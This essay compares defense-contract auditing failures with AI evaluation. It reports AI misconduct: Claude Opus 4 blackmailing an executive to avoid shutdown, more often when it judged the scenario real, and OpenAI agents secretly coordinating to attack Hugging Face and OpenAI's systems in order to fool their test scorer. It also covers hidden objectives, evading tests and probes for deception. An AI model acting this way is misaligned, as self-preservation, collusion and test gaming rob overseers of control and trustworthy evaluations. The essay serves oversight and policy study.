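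MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the government's records until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The $4.6 million settlement resolved a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

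The company admitted these facts, but the announcement does not establish whether anyone knew in 2021 that the first score was wrong. Although a small company can misread a technical requirement, leaving the score uncorrected for 11 months after the consultant's warning is much harder to excuse. A developer that certifies test results should therefore have to correct the certificate promptly once it learns that a figure is wrong.

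MORSECORP's case was probably not rare. John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency said that only 25 percent of the companies it had assessed over several years met the requirements, according to PubK Group. If the agency picked companies it was already worried about, the share of all companies that met the requirements would be higher.

Contractors have doubts about their own scores too. MeriTalk reports that in a 2026 survey of 302 contractors, the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. But the share of companies that were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89 to 65 percent. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* reports much higher confidence, with 96 percent confident that their score would survive scrutiny. Kiteworks sells security software to these companies. The two surveys also used different wording, and neither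 tested whether the scores were right.

### Outside inspections, and why the Pentagon suspended them

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) in 2020 to confirm that contractors had the required security. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Most with sensitive defense information must be inspected by an accredited outside firm every three years, and the Pentagon's own assessors inspect those with the most critical information. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

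The outside inspections were due to become mandatory on November 10, 2026. The Pentagon suspended them on July 13, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The department said it did so because "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Contractors still have to protect the information and assess themselves, and government assessors still inspect selected companies.

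A task force then reviewed the program. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Their support is unsurprising because many respondents would have had to pay for the inspections. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

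The complaint about cost is partly valid for small companies, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. According to GAO, the Pentagon estimates that an assessment costs $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. At the top of that range, an assessment every three years would cost about $39,000 a year, or 4 percent of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales. That excludes the cost of the security measures themselves, which the company was already required to have.

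The same complaint would carry little weight from a leading AI developer such as Anthropic, given what it spends on compute. Only a few developers are in that position, compared with about 200,000 defense suppliers. GAO's other concern, that there might not be enough qualified inspectors, could be more serious for AI, because few people outside the developers know how to test the most capable models.

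Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also wanted the program to rely less on assessments of a single point in time. A company can connect an insecure server after it passes an inspection. Similarly, a developer can train a model further after testing it, so a test certificate has to identify the version it covers.

### Thirty years of falsified steel tests

Bradken is the Navy's leading supplier of cast high-yield steel for submarines. Shipbuilders make hulls from its castings, which must meet Navy standards for strength and toughness so that a hull will not fail in a collision. For 30 years, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, produced castings for the Navy, many of which had failed their lab tests. The Department of Justice says Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results for more than 240 productions of steel.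 That was nearly half of the steel the company made for Navy submarines, according to The Hill's *Supplier delivered bad steel to Navy for subs, say court documents*.

The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a lab employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. Prosecutors had no evidence that Bradken's management knew before then, according to Foundry Management & Technology's *Bradken Admits Defective Castings, Falsified Tests*. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies but wrongly suggested that fraud was not the cause.

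Bradken paid $10,896,924 to settle the civil case, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. Pays $10.8 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement agreement describes false results for at least 50 batches made between 2009 and 2017. Prosecutors also charged the company but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it kept to certain terms. A judge later sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

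Thomas told investigators that she had passed some failed samples because she thought it was "stupid" to require tests at −100 degrees Fahrenheit. She may have been right about the temperature, but the Navy had asked for the results and could not decide whether the failures mattered without seeing them. An AI safety team with better intentions could similarly leave out an alarming result because it considers the test unrealistic. The team should report the result and explain what is wrong with the test.

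For nearly a decade after Bradken bought the foundry, its controls did not catch the fraud. Thomas ran the lab that produced the results, so a buyer who read only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. AI developers can make this kind of fraud harder by having software save every question and answer as a test runs. An auditor can also repeat the test years later on a saved copy of the model, which isn't possible with a strength test because it breaks the sample.

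### Announced scores and independent scores

Two well-known gaps in AI results, both from 2025, arose without anyone altering a score.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one people could download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in a note to its announcement, so an attentive reader could have learned that the high rank belonged to a different model, but not how much lower the released model would rank.

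OpenAI's o3 had a similar gap on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

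OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure, close to what Epoch later found. So OpenAI could probably have certified the 25 percent truthfully, provided it stated the version and settings in the certificate. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. A reader would want to know this, though it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on those problems.

In both cases the company gained from a high score, and outsiders could soon test the released model themselves. If a score on a dangerous skill is too low, outsiders will find it harder to correct. Developers often remove some safeguards for such a test to see what the model can do without them, and outsiders usually can't get that version. If the company doesn't release the model, they can't test it at all.

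### How a true score can mislead

The number of attempts can change a result enormously. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. If a developer gives it one attempt, it will usually fail. With ten independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 89 percent

A developer could report either 20 percent or 89 percent without lying. The higher figure is more relevant when a criminal can keep trying without getting caught, and the lower one when a single failure would set off an alarm. The certificate should give the number of attempts and, ideally, the results for both cases.

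Prompts and tools affect test results, as do the computing limits that AISI studied. A model that fails when a tester only asks it to find a flaw in a program may succeed when given a plan to follow, software for running code, and a reminder to check its work.

Developers can also run many tests and report one. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on LMArena before it released Llama 4. Imagine 27 equally good versions taking a test of 100 questions, each with a 50 percent chance of answering any question correctly. Luck alone would spread their scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points:

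√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5

The best of 27 would typically score about two standard deviations above average, or 60. If the test measured a dangerous skill, the developer could instead report the worst score, about 40. Each would be a real test result, but neither would describe the model well. A list of all 27 scores would make the selection obvious.

Rare behavior raises a different problem. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations, the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests is:

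0.9999^1,000 = 90 percent

If a model behaves dangerously in one of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations with customers would produce about 100 cases. The developer could certify that it ran 1,000 tests and saw no dangerous behavior, but a claim that the model never behaves dangerously would be false. Reporting the number of tests lets a reader see how common a problem could be and still go unnoticed.

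### Models that behave differently when tested

An AI model, unlike a steel sample, can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where an executive planned to shut them down, and gave them the means to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1 percent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test.

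This comparison does not prove that recognizing the test caused the better behavior. Anthropic did not control whether the model suspected a test, and the runs in which it did may have differed from the others in other respects. A model's written reasoning may also omit things that affect its answer. But the gap is large enough that a good test score can be poor evidence of how a model behaves in actual use.

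Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build a broader argument on such results in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control, but most testing only observes what the model does. If a model with a hidden objective behaves perfectly in every test, its record will be identical to that of a model without one.

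Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test, while a model with one passes half the time. If the model passes, the auditor can lower the estimate to:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.3 percent

If a model with a hidden objective can recognize the test and always pass it, the auditor learns nothing from a pass, and the chance that the model has such an objective is still 10 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would not help.

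Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing can show that a model has a particular ability, or measure how often it makes a certain kind of error. If a model breaks into a test network, the developer has proof that it can, but if it fails, the developer knows only that it failed with that version, those tools and that amount of effort. A failure after skilled testers have tried hard for weeks is still useful evidence, and a regulator may reasonably act on it, but an officer should certify the testers' effort and the result, not that the model lacks the ability.

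### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. One method is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers a model computes internally to estimate, for instance, whether its answer is deceptive. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones.

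That sounds close to a lie detector, but the usefulness of an alarm depends on how often models lie. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, a probe that catches 95 percent would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag 999 honest ones:

95 / (95 + 999) = 9 percent

More than nine in ten alarms would be false. An investigator could use them to decide what to examine, but not as proof of deception. The probe might also miss kinds of deception that weren't in the examples its makers used.

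For this reason, Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that combines three kinds of evidence. For example, to support a developer's claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, a probe would have to detect when a request calls for a refusal. Evaluators would then disable the parts of the model that seem responsible and check that it refuses less often. Finally, they would compare the model before and after safety training to see whether the mechanism appeared in between. An independent body would set the minimum scores in advance, and the evaluators would publish the outcome even if the claim failed.

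Setting the standard and promising publication before anyone sees the results would improve ordinary tests too, because a developer could not lower the standard afterward or hide a failure. Internal evidence will take longer. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments are feasible in secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full procedure is not yet feasible for models above 405 billion. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters.

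Seth and Sankarapu also take seriously the objection that this evidence could be as fragile as the tests it is meant to strengthen. A probe can give consistent readings without measuring what makes the model safe, and a developer could train a model to produce reassuring readings. Three methods that agree are harder to fool than one, but nobody has shown how much harder. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments ask developers for narrower claims. Governments could sensibly do that already, since a claim about specific tests doesn't require a breakthrough in interpreting a model's internal workings.

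### When the definition of safe changes

A developer might instead certify that its model stayed below the danger thresholds in its own safety framework. These published documents describe what level of ability would be too dangerous, how the developer will test for it, and what the developer will do if a model reaches it. This claim is more specific than "safe", but the developer can change its meaning by rewriting the framework.

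Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the frameworks of 12 developers and compared successive versions, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the developer had to do, such as when it must test or how firmly it promised. Eight of the revisions Zhu traced came with some account from the developer of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes:

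| What the developer's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36 percent |
| Only the commitment or general subject | 134 | 34 percent |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30 percent |

Zhu's headline figure, that developers left 64 percent of the changes unidentified, combines the last two rows. Some readers may find that harsh, because an account that mentions the general subject gives them somewhere to look. If such accounts are counted as identifying the change, the figure falls to 30 percent. xAI gave no account of its four revisions, so they are not in the table.

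Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the stricter count, developers failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide the weakened ones. People writing a summary may be more eager to describe a new safety measure than a weakened commitment.

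Revising a threshold can turn a factual question into a matter of opinion. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. A later version dropped the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its thresholds as "sharpened". An auditor could at least have asked under the old wording whether the rate of progress had doubled since a stated period, but must now first decide which history to use and how much faster is substantial.

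Zhu's percentages are less certain than the quotations. Claude models did the first round of coding and the independent checks, and no other person repeated Zhu's work. Different models often disagreed about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. On a sample of 50 commitments, two newer models came within a few percentage points of Zhu's stricter figure. But they used Zhu's rulebook, so their agreement shows that the rules are fairly consistent, not that they are the right rules. Zhu also did not compare the frameworks with rules in other industries, which may change just as quietly.

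Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text, known as a redline, would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. By the stricter count, the announcement of that revision left 58 of them unidentified. Any word processor can produce a redline at almost no cost, so the usual objections to the cost of disclosure hardly apply.

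### What an evaluation certificate could contain

An officer could certify the facts of a developer's testing much as a contractor certifies its quotes and labor records:

| What the officer certifies | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| The exact model tested, and how it differs from the one in use | Compare the saved files |
| Every test of the listed dangers, including unfinished ones | Compare the list with computing logs |
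| Prompts, tools, time limits, number of attempts and safeguards | Repeat a sample of the tests |
| All results, and how the developer graded them | Regrade saved answers |
| Whether the developer had the questions in advance | Search training data and contracts |
| Signs that the model recognized a test | Search its saved reasoning |
| The framework version and thresholds in force | Read the dated text |

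The developer could still state its conclusion, for example that the model would give a criminal little help with hacking, but it would label this a judgment and give its reasons. Suppose it bases that conclusion on a test in which the model broke into 10 percent of the target networks, but leaves out a later test in which better tools raised the figure to 45 percent. The certificate would be false because it omitted the later result, and an auditor would not have to prove that the conclusion was unreasonable.

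The same rule would protect a developer that made an honest mistake of judgment. If it disclosed both results, explained why it thought the second test was unrealistic, and turned out to be wrong, its certificate would still be true. A regulator could order new safeguards but could not accuse the developer of hiding evidence. Without that protection, officers would either refuse to sign or fill the certificate with so many qualifications that nobody could use it.

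Developers would object that they run thousands of small tests during training and could not certify each one. TINA suggests a limit, since its standard is what a prudent buyer would expect to matter. A developer could report every test on a model it plans to release or use internally, and any earlier result that a prudent regulator would expect to change the decision. The two sides could still disagree about which earlier results qualify, but contractors and the Pentagon have applied similar wording since the 1960s despite such disputes.

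The full certificate would have to go to the regulator rather than automatically to the public, because some test questions need to stay secret. The public version could include the scores, the number of attempts and a description of the settings, and show where the developer had removed something.

The officer would have to update the certificate after further training, as with compute, and also when the developer gives the model new tools or learns of a better way to test it. A minor correction to the model's tone should not require months of new testing, so the developer could rerun a small set of tests after each change and repeat the full set if the scores moved by more than a stated amount.

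A developer could still choose easy tests under the certificate. A company could ask a model ten simple questions about hacking, report all ten answers accurately, and have nothing to correct. The regulator would see from the settings how little the company had tried, but it would need the power to require harder tests. The Pentagon avoids this problem with steel because the Navy, not the foundry, decides how strong a submarine's hull must be.

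## What makes an auditor's opinion reliable?

A certificate for compute or test results is worth little unless someone competent checks it and reports the findings honestly. After DCAA had been checking contractors' figures for more than 40 years, GAO reviewed 69 of its audits and related assignments. GAO found serious faults in 65 and lesser faults in the other four, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Widespread DCAA Audit Problems Leave Billions of Taxpayer Dollars Vulnerable to Fraud*.

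An auditor's approval is useful only if a faulty company is less likely to get it than a sound one. Suppose 30 percent of contractors have a faulty billing system, and a careful auditor catches 80 percent of those and never criticizes a sound one. If this auditor approves a system, the chance that it is faulty falls from 30 percent to:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8 percent

If a careless auditor catches only 10 percent of the faulty systems, an approval hardly changes anything:

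(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28 percent

The two approvals would look the same on paper. A reader has to know how the auditor worked to tell them apart.

### A billing system that did not exist

DCAA auditors once spent 530 hours auditing a research grantee's billing system, which did not exist, and reported that its controls were adequate. DCAA later agreed that it should have relied on an existing report about how the grantee managed its cash.

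In other cases, the auditors found real faults and then removed them from the report. GAO describes a contractor working on the reconstruction of Iraq that objected to a draft report listing eight significant faults in its accounting system. The auditors dropped five and turned the other three into suggestions, without doing any new work. Supervisors told staff to delete some audit documents, create others, and in one case copy a former supervisor's signature onto the new documents. DCAA later promoted a supervisor who had approved altered documents to a job overseeing quality control for thousands of audits.

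An auditor reviewing a company that made combat systems skipped detailed tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it". DCAA also gave the company seven months to deal with six significant faults before issuing the report, then dropped two and downgraded the other four.

By September 2009 DCAA had withdrawn 80 audit reports. GAO had picked offices that mostly gave contractors clean opinions, so 65 out of 69 is not a failure rate for the whole agency. But other offices had problems too. GAO's earlier investigation of complaints at three locations in California had found faults in all 14 audits and all 62 pricing reports it examined.

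### Targets, pressure and weak review

GAO blamed a system that measured success by the number of reports. DCAA was carrying out 30,000 or more audits a year with 3,600 auditors. If each auditor worked 1,800 hours a year, the average audit got:

(3,600 × 1,800) / 30,000 = 216 hours

That is less than six weeks of one person's time, and some of these audits covered the accounts of very large companies. Auditors told GAO that having so few hours directly limited how much they could test. Auditors at one office had 20 to 30 days to finish a report in time for a price negotiation, and they issued reports before supervisors had finished reviewing the work.

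Auditors could save time most easily by cutting back on testing. In 33 of the 37 audits of contractors' internal controls that GAO reviewed, the auditors had not tested enough to support their opinion. For many controls, they wrote down how they understood the control to work but never checked whether it worked that way. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by reporting that a developer's safeguards work after only reading its safety policy and interviewing the people who wrote it.

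A weak audit also affected later decisions and audits. Contracting officers relied on an approval for three years or more, and DCAA did less testing at companies it had already approved.

Contractors and the government's own buyers also put pressure on auditors. At the start of one audit of a satellite launch proposal, officials from the company and from the Air Force office buying the launches met a DCAA regional manager to work out how to get a favorable opinion. The company did not supply all the cost information the auditors asked for. The manager told the auditors they could not use the missing information as grounds for an "adverse" opinion, and they gave a milder one. The Air Force then agreed to a $967 million contract. According to Kutz, the contract included $271 million in improper compensation for losses in the company's commercial business, of which the Pentagon had already paid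 $101 million.

The manager's instruction rewarded the contractor for withholding data. An auditor who cannot get the evidence should say so in the opinion, because otherwise companies have an incentive to withhold evidence, especially when it is damaging.

In another audit, DCAA managers threatened to discipline a senior auditor unless he deleted his findings and changed his opinion to "adequate". In a third, an auditor found ten significant faults in a billing system. Her manager took her off the audit, and her replacement dropped eight of the ten.

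DCAA's internal reviewers were supposed to catch such problems, but they gave passing scores to deficient audits. DCAA rated offices satisfactory even when the reviewers' working papers showed serious problems there.

### What DCAA changed

DCAA dropped its production targets and set up a website for anonymous complaints. It stopped its auditors from helping contractors in ways that compromised the auditors' independence. It also removed more than 200 contractors from a program that let them send invoices for payment without prior review. In March 2009 the Pentagon created a committee to oversee the agency. In September DCAA's director said the agency would need up to two years to fix its methods before outsiders reviewed them again.

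GAO wanted larger changes. It suggested that Congress give DCAA some of the legal protections that inspectors general have, and later consider moving it higher in the Pentagon or replacing it with an independent audit agency for the whole government. Congress never created that agency, and DCAA is still part of the Defense Department, whose purchases it audits.

DCAA issued more than 22,000 reports a year before the reforms and 2,465 in fiscal year 2024, with a workforce of about the same size. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of work, but the difference is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

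In the years after the reforms, slower audits led to a backlog of contractors' yearly cost statements. In 2017 Congress set a one-year deadline for auditing each statement and told the Pentagon to bring in private audit firms. AI evaluators have even less time, because a developer may replace a model before a thorough report on it appears.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI company so far followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to study how the agents had behaved. They published a 91-page report on August 26. OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

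The investigators learned that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score their test so that they could fool it.

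The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They answered seven agreed questions, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and July 19. The scope excluded this, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, and how training had produced such behavior.

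The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not take it directly from the company's systems. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had.

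They then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. If 5 percent of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, the chance of a sample containing none of them would be:

0.95^100 = 0.6 percent

METR concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. DCAA could not make this kind of check on subcontracts because it had no master list to sample from. However, METR's list came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal messages missing from the board itself.

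The researchers could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. There were also far too many transcripts for three people to read, and many were millions of tokens long. The researchers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help, but METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them. An auditor who used a contractor's accountants to check the contractor's accounts would have a similar problem.

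METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the rest, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

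In a footnote, the researchers add that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and editing. They stand by their main conclusions. The DCAA auditor who skipped tests felt a similar pressure, but METR disclosed it, so its readers can take it into account. DCAA's auditors also had less excuse, because they had a legal right to be there, while METR needs another invitation to investigate again.

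Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation of the breach. That is nearly right, though OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Those advisers were helping OpenAI with its own investigation, so they were not independent investigators.

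### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training and talk to staff, without having to wait for an incident or work in short visits. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic admits that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

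Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $50 million a year, and the evaluator thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. An honest but harsh report would then cost the evaluator an average of $10 million a year. If every developer paid into a common fund that chose the evaluators, no single developer could impose that cost.

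Accenture also makes money by helping other firms use Claude. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic for this work, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. A report that put customers off Claude would hurt that business. GAO objected to a milder conflict of this kind at DCAA, where some auditors had done other work for contractors that they later audited.

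On the other hand, Accenture is a large company with many other clients, so it could survive the loss of Anthropic's fees more easily than a small firm that only evaluated AI. It also has a reputation to protect. These are reasons to think the arrangement may work, but it would be more convincing if Accenture's evaluators had no share in the profits from selling Claude, and if someone other than Anthropic could renew or end the contract.

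Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to like the people around them and see problems as those people do. DCAA has permanent offices at the larger contractors, and it treated some of those contractors generously. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but AI developers are reluctant to allow it because evaluators would take what they learned at one company to the next.

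### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private talks, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies were worried about trade secrets.

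*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications on October 5, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

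Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with METR's October assessment of the company, unless "what to publish" means only the conclusions. METR was free to state its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Companies reasonably fear that evaluators might leak their secrets. A training method that saves a developer a large share of its compute may fit in a few sentences, and evaluators who have read them can't forget them when they move to a competitor. Measures under discussion include having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

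Having company staff watch the evaluators could seriously weaken an evaluation, because employees may not speak freely about a safety problem while a colleague listens. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time seems more acceptable, although it would worsen the shortage of qualified people. Defense contractors also feared leaks about their costs. DCAA's auditors see the accounts of rival companies, and federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. A similar penalty for AI evaluators would protect secrets without giving the developer control over the report.

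Confidentiality is harder to handle when the secret itself creates the risk. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk. Suppose evaluators find that a new training method makes a model hide its reasoning. The developer can fairly call the method a secret, but the public cannot understand the finding without knowing the method.

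Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. The evaluator should also make the final decision on whether the public version fairly represents the full one. METR's statement on OpenAI's cuts is a modest step toward this. The company should still be able to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. At DCAA, the trouble began when contractors' objections led to changed findings without any new evidence.

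### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can describe anything from an afternoon of questions to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and a proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
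| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the full range of systems and practices, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would stop a company from presenting a limited test as a full inspection. A buyer or regulator who wants protection against a developer that lies needs AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

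The Hugging Face investigation is hard to place on this scale. The researchers saw unredacted transcripts and interviewed nine OpenAI staff. This access was unusually deep, but it covered only one incident and about two and a half weeks of activity. Readers would learn more from separate ratings of an audit's depth and coverage.

An auditor with good access may also do too little testing. DCAA had legal rights to contractors' records that most AI evaluators lack, and still approved a billing system that did not exist. A level should therefore depend on the tests an auditor carried out rather than the access it had. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by calling for standard procedures that others can trace and repeat. They also propose that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when the facts behind them change, for example after further training.

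### How much access an audit needs

Developers and evaluators usually argue about access to a model's inner workings. Goyal and colleagues point out that an auditor may be able to compensate for limited access with more data or computing power. Their experiments, published in November 2026, varied access, data and computing power.

Each experiment used a small program, called a probe, trained to do the auditor's job. The experiments varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many of the model's answers it had, and how large it was, and measured how well each combination worked.

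The first task was to measure whether a model treats two groups of people differently. The test used 1,650 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no predictions, and the probe estimated the gap between the groups' average results. Seeing inside the models improved the estimates by only 0.01 to 0.03, while seeing more answers improved them by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the models' answers, which the auditor already has. For such an audit, a developer could reasonably refuse deeper access and offer more queries instead.

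In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes responded to the auditor's question with the model's answer to a different one, much as a foundry might send the lab a better piece of steel. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, a probe given only the final answers scored about 0.5, no matter how much data or computing power it had. Three kinds of added access raised the average score by 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, which together brought it to about 0.7.

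This result matters for self-reported claims because it covers companies that try to deceive the auditor. If a developer controls the connection, an auditor with black-box access may be unable to tell whether the answers come from the model it is supposed to be testing. Better access helps because the developer would have to keep a deception consistent in more places.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. These models process text in a series of layers, and the probe could see the numbers inside some of them. The average scores were:

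| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A single layer was worth slightly more than 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. If that holds for other models, a developer could give a lie-detection auditor one layer and withhold the rest. But the trade-off between layers and data varied. For Mistral, one of the four models, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for missing layers.

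The probes did much worse on lies unlike those in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one type of lie they did little better than guessing. More training data often made scores on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. An auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to what such a tool can do today.

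The exact numbers should not go into a law, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny and the probes in the third learned from lies that the models told on instruction. Better probes might also do more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues studied only access to the model itself, but checking many claims about compute or unreported tests depends on logs, invoices and interviews. Querying a model cannot show that its developer ran a test and left it out of the report.

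### Public testers under pressure

A government agency doesn't need a developer's fees, but it may need the developer's consent to test its models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), reports in September 2026 suggested that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

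The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources are two unnamed former officials. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

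The center was already weak. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. In April it lost a director within days of hiring, and the next one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

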